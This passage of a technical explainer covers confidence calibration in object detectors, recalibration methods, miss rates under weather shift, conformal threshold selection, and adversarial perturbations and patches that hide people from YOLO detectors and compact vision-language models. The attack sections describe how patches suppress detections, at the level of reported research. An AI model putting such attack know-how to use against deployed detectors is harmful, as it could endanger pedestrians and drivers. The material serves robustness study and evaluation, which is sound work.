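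More recent work supports the ranking. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detectors for automated driving and reports consistently low calibration errors for YOLO-based detectors in both clear and bad weather. Faster R-CNN had an error of 20.2 in clear weather, and DETR, the original transformer detector, had the largest error.

This seems to contradict the experience of the forum user whose YOLO26 model worked best at a threshold of 0.003. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a YOLOv8 model was trained to find dislocations, tiny defects in crystals, in electron microscope images. The researchers tried several thresholds on part of one image and chose 0.025, a tenth of Ultralytics' default of 0.25. The model's count on the benchmark image was then 98.6% accurate. The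 validation images had suggested a very different threshold. An accurate count does not prove that every box was correct, because misses and false alarms can balance, but the default threshold would clearly have discarded many real defects.

Both kinds of result can be true, because average error mostly reflects the most common scores and the studies tested different tasks. The driving study used ordinary road scenes, whereas both models with extremely low scores were used to detect tiny objects of a single class. A YOLO model with a low published calibration error can therefore still give scores that are far too low on a particular user's images. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of YOLOv5 to YOLO27, recommends that future evaluations report calibration error alongside accuracy.

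### Adjusting the scores after training

Recalibration leaves the network as it is and passes its scores through a correction. In Kuzucu and colleagues' version, it takes five steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled images that it has not been trained on but that resemble those it will meet in use.
2. For each class, discard the boxes below a low cut-off, so that the mass of near-zero scores does not dominate the fit.
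3. Match the remaining boxes to the real objects and record a target for each: its IoU, or simply 1 for correct and 0 for wrong if the aim is a low D-ECE.
4. Fit a function that turns scores into targets.
5. Choose a new confidence threshold for the corrected scores.

Platt scaling uses a function with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It converts the score s back to its logit, multiplies it by a, adds b, and applies the sigmoid again:

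corrected score = σ(a × logit(s) + b).

The fitting procedure chooses the a and b that minimise the cross-entropy between corrected scores and targets. For the invented detector with 400 boxes, the targets are 1 and 0, and the correction should turn 0.9 into 0.78 and 0.4 into 0.50. The logits of 0.9 and 0.4 are 2.20 and −0.41, and those of 0.78 and 0.50 are 1.27 and 0, which gives a ≈ 0.49 and b ≈ 0.20. With these values, scores above about 0.6 fall and scores below it rise.

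Temperature scaling, the usual method in earlier comparisons, only multiplies the logit by a. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so it stays at 0.5, and no other score can cross 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore could not raise the boxes at 0.4 to 0.50. On Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues got a LaECE₀ of 12.7 with temperature scaling and 9.6 with Platt scaling, using the same cut-offs and a separate fit for each class in both cases.

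Isotonic regression finds the function that comes closest to the targets without ever falling as the score rises, and it assumes no particular curve. Take five boxes with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and IoUs of 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The IoUs rise with the score except in one place, where 0.6 comes before 0.4. The method replaces both with their average, 0.5, so the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With thousands of boxes, the result is a rising curve that can bend wherever this fits the data better. The drawbacks are that some boxes end up with equal scores and that a curve fitted to a small set of images may follow chance variation.

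Kuzucu and colleagues applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 14 detectors on COCO. Without correction, the detectors' LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6 to 34.4. Platt scaling reduced the range to 8.6–10.7, and isotonic regression to 6.7–8.9. There is less evidence for current YOLO versions, and it is less consistent. *Detection and Geographic Localization of Natural Objects in the Wild* (2025) tested corrections on several palm tree detectors, including YOLOv10 and YOLO11. Isotonic regression gave the lowest LaECE₀ for most of them, but temperature scaling was better for YOLOv10.

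### What recalibration leaves unchanged

In both methods, the corrected score never falls as the original score rises, so boxes within a class stay in the same order, apart from ties. Recalibration can move a box above a fixed threshold, for example by changing its score from 0.40 to 0.50, but lowering the threshold would have the same effect. Recalibration cannot add a box that the detector did not return.

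Kuzucu and colleagues fitted their corrections on clear images and applied them to Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the street scenes. Deformable DETR's LaECE₀ fell from 18.5 to 11.3 with Platt scaling and to 10.0 with isotonic regression. They also measured accuracy with the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which combines misses, false alarms and loosely fitting boxes and is 0 for a perfect detector. Before correction, the LRP was 57.2 on clear images and 69.4 on foggy ones. On the foggy images it was still 69.4 after Platt scaling and was 69.5 after isotonic regression. The corrected scores described the remaining boxes better, but the detector was no better at finding cars in fog. Oksuz and colleagues saw the same on a large set of everyday photographs, where a correction reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3 to 17.7 but left its LRP at 74.7.

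A correction may also fail on new images. On Obj45K, a set of photographs from a different source than COCO, Deformable DETR's LaECE₀ rose slightly, from 16.4 to 17.0 with Platt scaling and to 17.2 with isotonic regression. The correction helped in fog because the relation between score and fit stayed similar enough, but that relation changed too much in the new photographs. There is even less reason to expect a correction to hold when someone alters the images on purpose.

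Even on familiar images, a detector can have a low calibration error while its scores for individual boxes are far off. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison, had a LaECE₀ of 6.7 after isotonic regression, but its score for an individual box still differed from the true IoU by 19.3 percentage points on average. The calibration error was lower because scores that were too high and scores that were too low offset each other within the bins.

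### Precision is not presence

After correction, Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects in the test photographs, and 89.9% of its boxes were correct. The other 22.7% of the objects had no matching box and therefore no score, so none of the calibration errors in this section account for them.

Calibration leaves out missed objects by definition. It concerns the chance that a box is correct, given that the detector has returned it with a certain score. Someone worried about a missed pedestrian needs to know the recall, which is the chance that the detector returns a box when a pedestrian is there. Küppers and colleagues explain that they calibrated scores to precision because they could not calibrate them to recall. Missed objects have no score to adjust, and someone who sees only the detector's final list has no access to the candidates it rejected.

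Suppose a set of photographs contains 1,000 cars, and a detector returns 500 boxes, all with a score of 0.9, of which 450 are correct. Its D-ECE is zero, and it misses 550 cars. Now suppose that interference leaves only 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 90 are correct. The D-ECE is still zero, but the detector misses 910 cars. If interference removed every box, the D-ECE could not be calculated.

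Riedlinger and colleagues tried to recalibrate the probability of empty space that they had derived from conventional detectors' scores. For regions of 1,000 pixels, temperature scaling reduced the average gap from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002. But when they applied the same correction to regions of other sizes, the results were about as bad as without it, because the correction had been fitted to how often 1,000-pixel regions are empty. They conclude that a detector makes no prediction about emptiness, so there is nothing to recalibrate.

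Combining several detectors can recover part of the missing information. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) groups similar boxes from several models and averages their scores, counting a model that returned no box in a group as 0. If four of five models give an object 0.8 and the fifth finds nothing, the average is 0.64. A missing box therefore counts as evidence, but an object that all five models miss still gets no score.

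When a detector reports nothing at a location, the chance that an object is there anyway depends on how often objects appear there and how often the detector finds them under current conditions. A calibrated score provides neither figure. Suppose a pedestrian stands in a certain part of the picture in 100 of 1,000 images, and the detector never raises a false alarm there. If it finds 77 of the 100 pedestrians, it draws no box there in 923 images, and 2.5% of those contain a pedestrian. If darkness or interference reduces the number it finds to 20, it draws no box there in 980 images, and 8.2% of those contain a pedestrian.

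## Tests in bad weather, at night and on unfamiliar roads

The drop from 77 detected pedestrians to 20 in the last example was invented, but researchers have measured large losses on real roads without an attack. The cause is called distribution shift, which means that the images a detector processes in use differ from those it was trained on. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) distinguish several forms of it in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a review of how detectors perform in new settings. Weather, light or a different camera can change how the whole image looks. The mix of classes can also change, as when one city has more pedestrians than another, and objects can appear at other sizes or against other backgrounds. A car that drives from a sunny suburb into a foggy city centre encounters several of these changes at once.

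### From nuImages to other roads

Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in nuImages, a collection of street scenes. They then ran both detectors on BDD45K, 45,000 images they selected from another driving collection, BDD100K. These images come from different cities and cameras, and include rain, snow, fog and night. In nuImages the box around a bicycle includes its rider, but in BDD100K the rider has a separate box, so the researchers merged the two boxes to keep this difference in labelling from counting as detector errors.

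Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 55.0 on nuImages validation images to 23.2 on BDD45K, and ATSS's fell from 56.9 to 25.1. Part of the drop is due to BDD100K being a harder dataset rather than to the shift.

For each class, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that gave the lowest LRP on nuImages validation images, then used the same threshold on the new roads. With such a threshold, the share of boxes that are false alarms is normally close to the share of objects missed. The table shows the results on BDD45K and on copies of its images with added blur, noise, artificial fog or other damage.

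| Detector | Images | Boxes that were false alarms | Objects missed | Calibration error (LaECE, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD45K | 13.2% | 58.1% | 9.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD45K, damaged | 12.2% | 74.7% | 7.2 |
| ATSS | BDD45K | 14.2% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| ATSS | BDD45K, damaged | 14.3% | 72.5% | 6.8 |

Most of the errors were misses. For every 100 objects on the undamaged images, Faster R-CNN missed 58 and raised roughly 6 false alarms. On the damaged images it found only a quarter of the objects. About 87% of its boxes were correct in both cases, so someone who checked only the boxes would have noticed no decline. The calibration error fell while the misses increased, much as in the invented example with 1,000 cars.

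The detectors in this test could also reject an image if their scores for it were too low. Faster R-CNN rejected about 6% of the BDD45K images, which is too few to explain a miss rate of 58%. Rejecting the most heavily damaged images carried no penalty, so the miss rates for damaged images may be too low.

The imbalance suggests that many real objects now scored below thresholds that had suited nuImages. Oksuz and colleagues also calculated the best thresholds for BDD45K, which rarely matched the ones in use. The difference was especially clear for bicycles. In a parallel test with everyday photographs, the best thresholds changed less between the two collections and the errors stayed close to balanced. Faster R-CNN missed 52.3% of the objects, and 48.5% of its boxes were false alarms.

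### Too high or too low

A detector can miss many objects without scoring its remaining detections too low. Before correction, Faster R-CNN was overconfident on BDD45K (LaECE 26.5), while ATSS was underconfident (LaECE 16.8). A linear correction fitted on nuImages reduced these errors to 9.8 and 9.0, respectively. It did not change LRP, and neither did recalibration in artificial fog.

Deshmukh and colleagues likewise write that a shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the direction can vary with the class, the size of the object and the region of the image. They base this on their reading of the field and did not measure it themselves. They add that recalibration is difficult without labelled images from the new setting. Nearly all the adaptation methods they compare address neither recall nor calibration.

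The highest scores in an image give some information about the conditions. Oksuz and colleagues took the three highest-scoring boxes in each image and averaged 1 minus the score. In their test with everyday photographs, this number rose as the damage to the images became more severe, and average precision was lower where the number was higher. But the number does not distinguish an obscured scene from an empty one. The researchers set the limit for refusing an image using high-uncertainty examples, which they made by blacking out the labelled objects in ordinary images. An empty road would also lack high scores because it has no objects to detect, but every image in the BDD45K test contained at least one object.

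### Choosing a threshold from a budget for misses

One response is to retrain the detector for the new conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) object that most such research reports only average precision, which doesn't show how many objects the detector misses at the confidence threshold used in practice. Gains on artificial fog also may not carry over to real fog. In its original test, a retrained detector called DA-Detect raised mean average precision on artificially fogged street scenes from 23.4 to 42.3. On photographs of real fog, Taylor and colleagues measured an average precision of 20.4 for DA-Detect and 21.4 for the detector they compared it with.

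They leave the detector as it is and choose its threshold by conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for models of many kinds. The user sets a budget α, such as 20%, for the expected share of missed objects. The threshold then follows in three steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images from the conditions in question, keeping even boxes with very low scores.
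2. For each possible threshold τ, calculate the share of real objects in each image that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. The average of these shares over the n images is R(τ).
3. Choose the highest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the next, unlabelled image in the worst case, where the detector misses everything in it. If the average share of misses over all n + 1 images is within the budget α in that case, it is within the budget whatever the new image contains. The new image must also be of the same kind as the others, so that each of the n + 1 images was equally likely to come last. The expected share of misses in the last image is then also at most α.

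With a budget of 20%, the measured share R(τ) must not exceed 19.4% if there are 128 labelled images, or 12% if there are 10. A small collection therefore requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

The proof also requires that the loss never rises as the threshold is lowered. Misses meet this requirement because a lower threshold only adds boxes, but the share of boxes that are false alarms can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such losses.

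The budget limits the average share of objects missed per image, which can differ greatly from the share missed across all images. Suppose a detector finds the only object in each of four images and misses all 20 objects in a fifth image. The average share missed per image is 20%, exactly on budget, although the detector has missed 20 of the 24 objects.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) had already used the method to set a detector's confidence threshold. One version of their loss depends only on whether the list has at least as many boxes as the image has objects, so a false alarm can make up for a miss. Taylor and colleagues repeated this on COCO with YOLOv8x and a limit of 2%. The list was too short in 1.5% of the test images, and the detector kept 18 boxes per image, compared with about 7 real objects. For their own tests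 in bad weather, they used the stricter loss in step 2, which counts a box only if it matches the object.

### Fog and night

The researchers ran all these tests on YOLOv8x with its original COCO weights, without adapting it to bad weather. They first used 889 real traffic photographs from the DAWN dataset, taken in fog, rain, snow or blowing sand, with 187 to 256 for each condition. They repeatedly split the photographs in half at random, chose the threshold on one half and counted misses on the other. They also tested on BDD100K, grouping its images by weather and time of day. The budget was 20% in every case.

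| Test images | Images used to choose the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all four conditions together | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each condition | the same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | the same night condition | within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

The single threshold for DAWN exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the result is not due to one unlucky split. A single threshold has to meet the budget only on average, so easier conditions can make up for the misses in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition prevent this. Their results of 18.8–19.4% are slightly under 20% largely because of the allowance for the unlabelled image.

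Separate thresholds also worked at night, but they let through more false boxes than all but a few applications could tolerate. BDD45K has about 12 labelled objects per image. If the night images are similar, finding 80% of the objects means about 10 correct boxes per image, alongside 117 false ones at the upper end of the range. Only about one box in 13 would then be real. A driving system could hardly move if it braked for every box, but it would miss real objects again if it ignored most of them.

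This is partly because lowering the threshold can recover only objects that have a box. Taylor and colleagues found that 11–18% of objects had no matching box even when they kept every box with a score of 0.001 or more. If 18% of objects in some condition have no matching box, a 20% miss budget requires the detector to find 80 of the remaining 82 in every 100, including those with very low scores. No threshold could meet a budget below 18%. The network may still have produced candidate boxes for these objects, since the researchers worked with the list left after NMS. A box on that list could also fail to match because it fitted badly.

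Taylor and colleagues describe a similar spread of false-alarm rates in medicine. In *Conformal risk control for pulmonary nodule detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a detector of small growths in lung scans, with a risk limit of 10%. The detector raised 2.25 false alarms per scan for growths that at least three human readers had marked, and 118 per scan on the set where the readers agreed least.

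### What one missed object is worth

A miss budget gives the user no say over the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, in which the user states how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. This number is λ. With M misses and F false alarms, the total cost is

λ × M + F.

Suppose a box has a probability p of marking a real object that no other box covers. Keeping the box leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Discarding it leads to a miss with probability p, at an expected cost of λp. Keeping the box is the better choice if

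1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

For someone who would accept 9 false alarms to avoid a miss, the limit is 1/10, or 0.10. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as 9, a box with a probability of 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.85 if kept and 1.35 if discarded, so keeping it is better. At a probability of 0.05, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so discarding the box is better. If both errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and the limit is 0.50.

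The same arithmetic shows how users weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms when they choose a threshold by its F1 score, as is common. On the BDD100K training images, the best F1 corresponded to a λ of about 1.8, which means counting a missed pedestrian as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. The best F2, which gives more weight to recall, corresponded to a λ of about 6.2.

The rule requires a calibrated probability, and YOLOv8x's confidence score is not one. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The trees use 68 values per box, including the score, the box's size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, the scores for other classes, and the network's uncertainty about each side. These values separate doubt about the class from doubt about the fit, which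 the confidence score merges. The researchers fitted the trees to 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K training images. The detector does not change, and the method works without information about the weather.

The study proposes this rule and a plan for testing it but had not yet reported the main evaluation, so it is still unclear whether the rule lowers the cost in bad weather compared with a well-chosen single threshold. In an early check on BDD100K validation images, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed shares by only 0.11 percentage points on average. In another, choosing a separate score threshold for each kind of weather changed the cost very little, to between 0.98 and 1.03 times the cost with one threshold for all. This suggests that a box with a given score was about equally likely to be real in different weather, even though fewer objects reached that score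 in bad conditions.

DAWN's fog images were an exception. At a λ of 10, the limit is 9.1%, but 17% of the boxes that the trees placed near this limit were real. The rule therefore discards some boxes in fog that are worth keeping. The trees learned to assign probabilities from BDD100K, and the probabilities they gave near the limit were too low for these images. Taylor and colleagues plan to test a separate correction for each condition. They also plan to combine the rule with a miss budget, raising the user's λ when the budget requires it, which would again need labelled images from each condition.

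### When the guarantee applies

Conformal risk control guarantees its budget only if the calibration images and the test image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. Randomly splitting a collection in half ensures this, but driving does not, because weather persists. Suppose 10% of the labelled images show fog, and the detector misses 60% of the objects in those and 15% in the rest. The average miss rate is 19.5%, within a 20% budget, but during an hour of driving in fog the detector misses 60% of objects.

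Choosing a threshold for each condition deals with this example, but the assumption must still hold within each condition. The fog on the road must resemble the fog in the labelled photographs, and the system must detect that it is in fog. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone, and their estimators could not reliably identify fog. Some versions of the guarantee cover images that are not exchangeable, but they add a penalty that grows with the difference between the calibration and test distributions, and in practice nobody knows how large that difference is. A condition missing from the labelled images, such as an emergency vehicle's flashing lights or a pattern designed to mislead the detector, has no threshold of its own, and a budget certified on other images does not limit how many objects the detector will miss there.

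## Attacks on digital images

In fog or at night, the camera records less of the scene, so people might also struggle to see some of the objects a detector misses. This is much less of a problem with attacks on digital images. Researchers take a stored photograph in which a detector finds, for example, a pedestrian, change some of the pixels, and run the detector again. The edit can't change the fact that a pedestrian was there when the photograph was taken, so if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the cause is the edited pixels and the detector's response to them.

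Some attacks change every pixel in the image so slightly that people barely notice. Others cover one area of the image with an adversarial patch, which is a conspicuous pattern. Someone could also print the patch and wear it. In both kinds of attack, a program searches for pixel values that push the detector's output towards the attacker's goal.

### How a small change causes a large drop

Under the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), a logit z of +2 gives a score of 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. An attack that shifts the logit from +2 to −2 therefore takes a confident detection below a threshold of 0.25, and it is discarded. A shift of the same size from +6 to +2 lowers the score much less, from 0.998 to 0.88.

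The logit is the logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s), so lowering it by 4 divides the odds by e⁴, or about 55, whatever the starting score. If the score were a true probability, a drop from 0.88 to 0.12 would require evidence about 55 times as likely to appear without a pedestrian as with one. In these experiments, a pedestrian is always present, and the pattern appears only because someone added it.

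Slight changes can shift the logit this far because there are so many of them. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, attacked a version of YOLOv3 that takes images of 416 by 416 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network receives 519,168 numbers. The attack could change each one by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness steps. If each change lowered the logit by 0.0000077, together they would lower it by 4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the logit by less than 0.01. This is only a rough picture, because a real network does not simply add up its inputs, but it explains why a calculated change can shift the logit far more than random noise of equal strength.

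An attack can succeed without moving the box. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a patch designed only to reduce the overlap between the detector's box and the person. The overlap fell to around 0.6, but the score stayed high enough for detection, and the attack failed on every image. Patches that lower the score work better. Cao and colleagues explain that the well-fitting box still exists inside the detector, but its score is below the threshold. Miller and colleagues found the same in many of the misses they traced in ordinary photographs.

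### Aims and access

Attacks can do more than lower scores. Chow and colleagues distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, attacks that fabricate objects, and attacks that change the labels but leave the boxes in place. In one of their examples, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still detects the car beside it. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any error, and its effect varies from image to image. One such attack left no boxes on a photograph of two cats but produced false boxes on three other photographs.

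All the attacks Chow and colleagues tested were white-box, meaning they need full access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can design the attack on another model and hope that it transfers to the target. In their tests, transferred attacks lost most of their effect. Images altered to mislead one version of YOLOv3 lowered its mAP on PASCAL VOC photographs from 83.4 to 0.6. The same images lowered a YOLOv3 with a different internal network only from 71.8 to 60.1, Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 55.6, and SSD from 76.1 to 72.7. The original detector also partly recovered, to an mAP of 25.3, when it processed the altered images at 352 by 352 pixels instead of 416 by 416.

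Patches designed to transfer to other detectors work better. Cao and colleagues developed one on YOLOv3, where it hid 64% of the people the detector had found without the patch. On seven other detectors, it hid between 35% (YOLOv4) and 72% (a small version of YOLOv3). These rates include people the detectors missed only because the patch covered part of them.

### Objectness or class

On older YOLO versions, an attacker can try to lower the objectness score or the class score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, compared patches designed to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, its score for the class "person", or the product of the two. They pasted the patches onto people in the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs and, as a control, pasted a square of random noise in the same way. The threshold was 0.4.

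| Pasted onto the person | People still found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Patch lowering the class score | 77.6% |
| Patch lowering the product | 39.3% |
| Patch lowering the objectness score | 26.5% |

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes on the original photographs as the reference, so the 100% in the first row excludes any people the detector missed in those photographs.

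The noise alone hid 12.9% of the people, and the patch against the class score hid only about 10 percentage points more. Such patches tended to make the detector report them as objects of another class. One of the patches designed against the product of the class and objectness scores came to resemble a teddy bear. A low score for "person" can therefore accompany a high objectness score, which means the detector still detects an object. The patch against objectness lowers that score too, whatever the class.

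This comparison is no longer possible on recent YOLO versions, which have no separate objectness score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10 by directly lowering the logits for "person".

### A patch that does not touch the object

Thys and colleagues' patches covered part of each person. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch for YOLOv3 that suppresses detections of objects elsewhere in the image. This can work because the network calculates each score from a wide area around the box. For the same reason, different padding slightly changed the bus's score in the earlier example.

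The patch was 80 to 120 pixels on each side in a 416-by-416 image, or about 4–8% of the image's area. Lee and Kolter placed it at random positions in COCO photographs, so it sometimes covered an object by chance. mAP fell from 55.4 to 13.8 (a 75% drop) with a threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9 to 7.2 (82%) with a threshold of 0.5, the default for live video.

The design of the patch accounts for only part of this loss. An earlier attack, DPatch, lowered mAP to 39.6 at the threshold of 0.001, and Lee and Kolter describe it as only marginally better than a random image. If so, pasting almost any picture into the photographs would lower mAP by more than ten points, and the design accounts for roughly the remaining 26.

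Lee and Kolter also show that a digital test can exaggerate an attack's effect. Their patch lowered mAP to 0.25 when its colour values could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but cameras cannot record such colours and ordinary image files cannot store them. The DPatch researchers had not enforced this limit, and their method lost most of its effect when it was restricted to valid colours.

### Eleven models and a grey square

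Even a blank patch in the middle of a person hides part of the evidence. When Bayer and colleagues covered half of the people in COCO images with plain grey squares, YOLOv10's average precision for people fell from 0.59 to 0.52. In the simplest of their experiments, the most effective patch lowered it by up to a further 0.16. Hiding part of the person therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the total loss.

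Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, built this control into their measure of success. They tested eleven models:

- three detectors with a fixed list of classes;
- three open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names;
- five compact vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box.

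Liang and colleagues used images that each showed exactly one person. Their main test had 331 photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC and a collection of people in patterned T-shirts. They designed a separate patch for each model, with full access to that model, and pasted it onto the centre of the person. The patch was a square with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. In a box of 100 by 250 pixels, the patch would be 50 by 50 pixels and cover 10% of the box, leaving the head and limbs visible.

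They first put a grey square of the same size as the adversarial patch in the same place and kept only the images in which the model still detected the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these images in which the patch then makes the detection fail, meaning that no box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person.

Suppose a detector misses the person in 20 of 100 images with the grey square and in 80 with the patch, including the same 20. The raw success rate is 80%, but this includes the 20 misses that the grey square would also have caused. Subtracting the two rates gives 60%, which is too low because the patch had only 80 people left to hide. It hid 60 of those 80, so the conditional rate is 75%.

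The grey square controls for the area the patch covers, but not for the presence of a pattern. An arbitrary busy pattern might disrupt a detector more than plain grey does. A noise square like the one Thys and colleagues used would have tested this.

The table shows the results on the 331 photographs at each model's usual threshold, which was 0.5 for the first three detectors and 0.3 for the next three. The vision-language models have no threshold. The three failure-type columns add up to the conditional rate, apart from rounding. The last column gives the conditional rate on 999 street images from the Waymo driving collection, which Liang and colleagues had not used to design the patches.

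| Model | Conditional success (%) | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | Conditional success, Waymo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
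| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Both YOLO models detected between 92% and 100% of the people in the original photographs, depending on the collection. When the patch replaced a grey square, YOLO11s missed 78.3% of the people it had detected with the square, and YOLO26s missed 65.3%. In more than 90% of these failures, the detector returned no box for a person.

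Chance could shift each rate by about five points, because there were at most 331 images. The gap between the two YOLO models is larger than that, but each model faced only one patch, and another patch might have been stronger or weaker. The rates also varied with the image collection. Both models failed on every image counted from the T-shirt collection, which supplied only 41 of the 331, while on PASCAL VOC the rates were 66.7% for YOLO11s and 50.5% for YOLO26s. On Waymo, the gap between the models widened to 47 points.

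### Missing and misplaced boxes

Liang and colleagues attribute the way a model fails mainly to the form of its output. With YOLO11s and YOLO26s, a patch removes the box by lowering its score below the threshold. PaliGemma and InternVL3 begin each box with a special token, and lowering that token's probability also removes the box. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always give an answer, so an attack can at most make that answer wrong. Of the five vision-language models, these three also had the lowest attack success rates.

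The researchers consider a missing box less dangerous than a misplaced one because a system that receives no box can detect the failure. This works if the system already has information that a person is in view, as in this test. A car that relies on a detector lacks that information, and the detector also returns an empty list for an empty road. Misplaced boxes are dangerous because they look like normal detections. A box on the patch is also smaller than the person, which could cause errors in a system that estimates distance from box size.

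A box classed as "elsewhere" can still be on the person. The category includes every box whose IoU is below 0.5 with both the person and the patch, so a box around the upper 45% of someone's body would count. The limit strongly affects the results for models that always return a box, such as Qwen3-VL-2B. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, its failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. Most of the additional failures were boxes that overlapped the person by more than half.

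The type of failure can also change with the setting. On the Waymo images, Grounding DINO Base returned no box in 1.4% of cases, compared with 29.9% in the main test. Most of its failures on Waymo were boxes in the wrong place. The YOLO detectors still failed mostly by returning no box.

### What a lower threshold recovers

If an attack only pushed scores slightly below the threshold, lowering the threshold would bring the people back. Liang and colleagues repeated the test at several thresholds. These are the conditional success rates for the three detectors with a fixed list of classes:

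| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

For YOLO11s, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 recovers only about 11 of every 100 people counted. About 22 still have a matching box that scores at least 0.5, and about 67 have none that scores above 0.1. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of −2.2, so in most of these images the attack pushed the logits of the matching boxes far below zero, into the range the detector normally gives background.

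For YOLO26s, the corresponding figures are about 35, 25 and 41, so the lower threshold recovers more than a third of the people hidden at 0.5, but about four in ten stay hidden. At Ultralytics' default threshold of 0.25, the attack succeeds against YOLO26s in more than half of the images.

The effect is much larger for Grounding DINO Tiny, whose rate falls from 63.6% at a threshold of 0.3 to 4.5% at 0.1. Nearly all of the people hidden at 0.3 still had a matching box with a score between 0.1 and 0.3, so a miss at 0.3 is a poor measure of how much the patch affected the detector.

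These breakdowns are correct only if the same images were counted at every threshold. Liang and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the selection with the grey square at each threshold, and a lower threshold would let more images through. They also did not measure how many false alarms the lower thresholds caused, so the sweep does not show that 0.1 would be a usable setting.

All the results come from white-box attacks with patches pasted into image files. The researchers limited the patches to smooth patterns in printable colours, but did not print or film any of them. They tested only patches designed to suppress detection.

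### High scores where nothing is there

The same kind of access also lets an attacker raise scores. The first report on Chow and colleagues' attacks, *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), shows a photograph of a person on a bicycle on which the attacked detector, SSD, draws many high-confidence boxes that do not fit any object. The change to the image is again almost invisible.

In their later study, the group compared these attacks on the same version of YOLOv3 and counted the boxes at different confidence thresholds.

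| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP (PASCAL VOC) | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | normal |
| Vanishing | 0.32 | far fewer at every threshold |
| Fabrication | 0.25 | far more |
| Mislabelling, with the second most likely class | 3.15 | almost unchanged |

A detector that misses every object on a street has almost the same mAP as one that detects many objects that aren't there. In a car, the first error could lead to hitting someone, while the second could lead to unnecessary braking.
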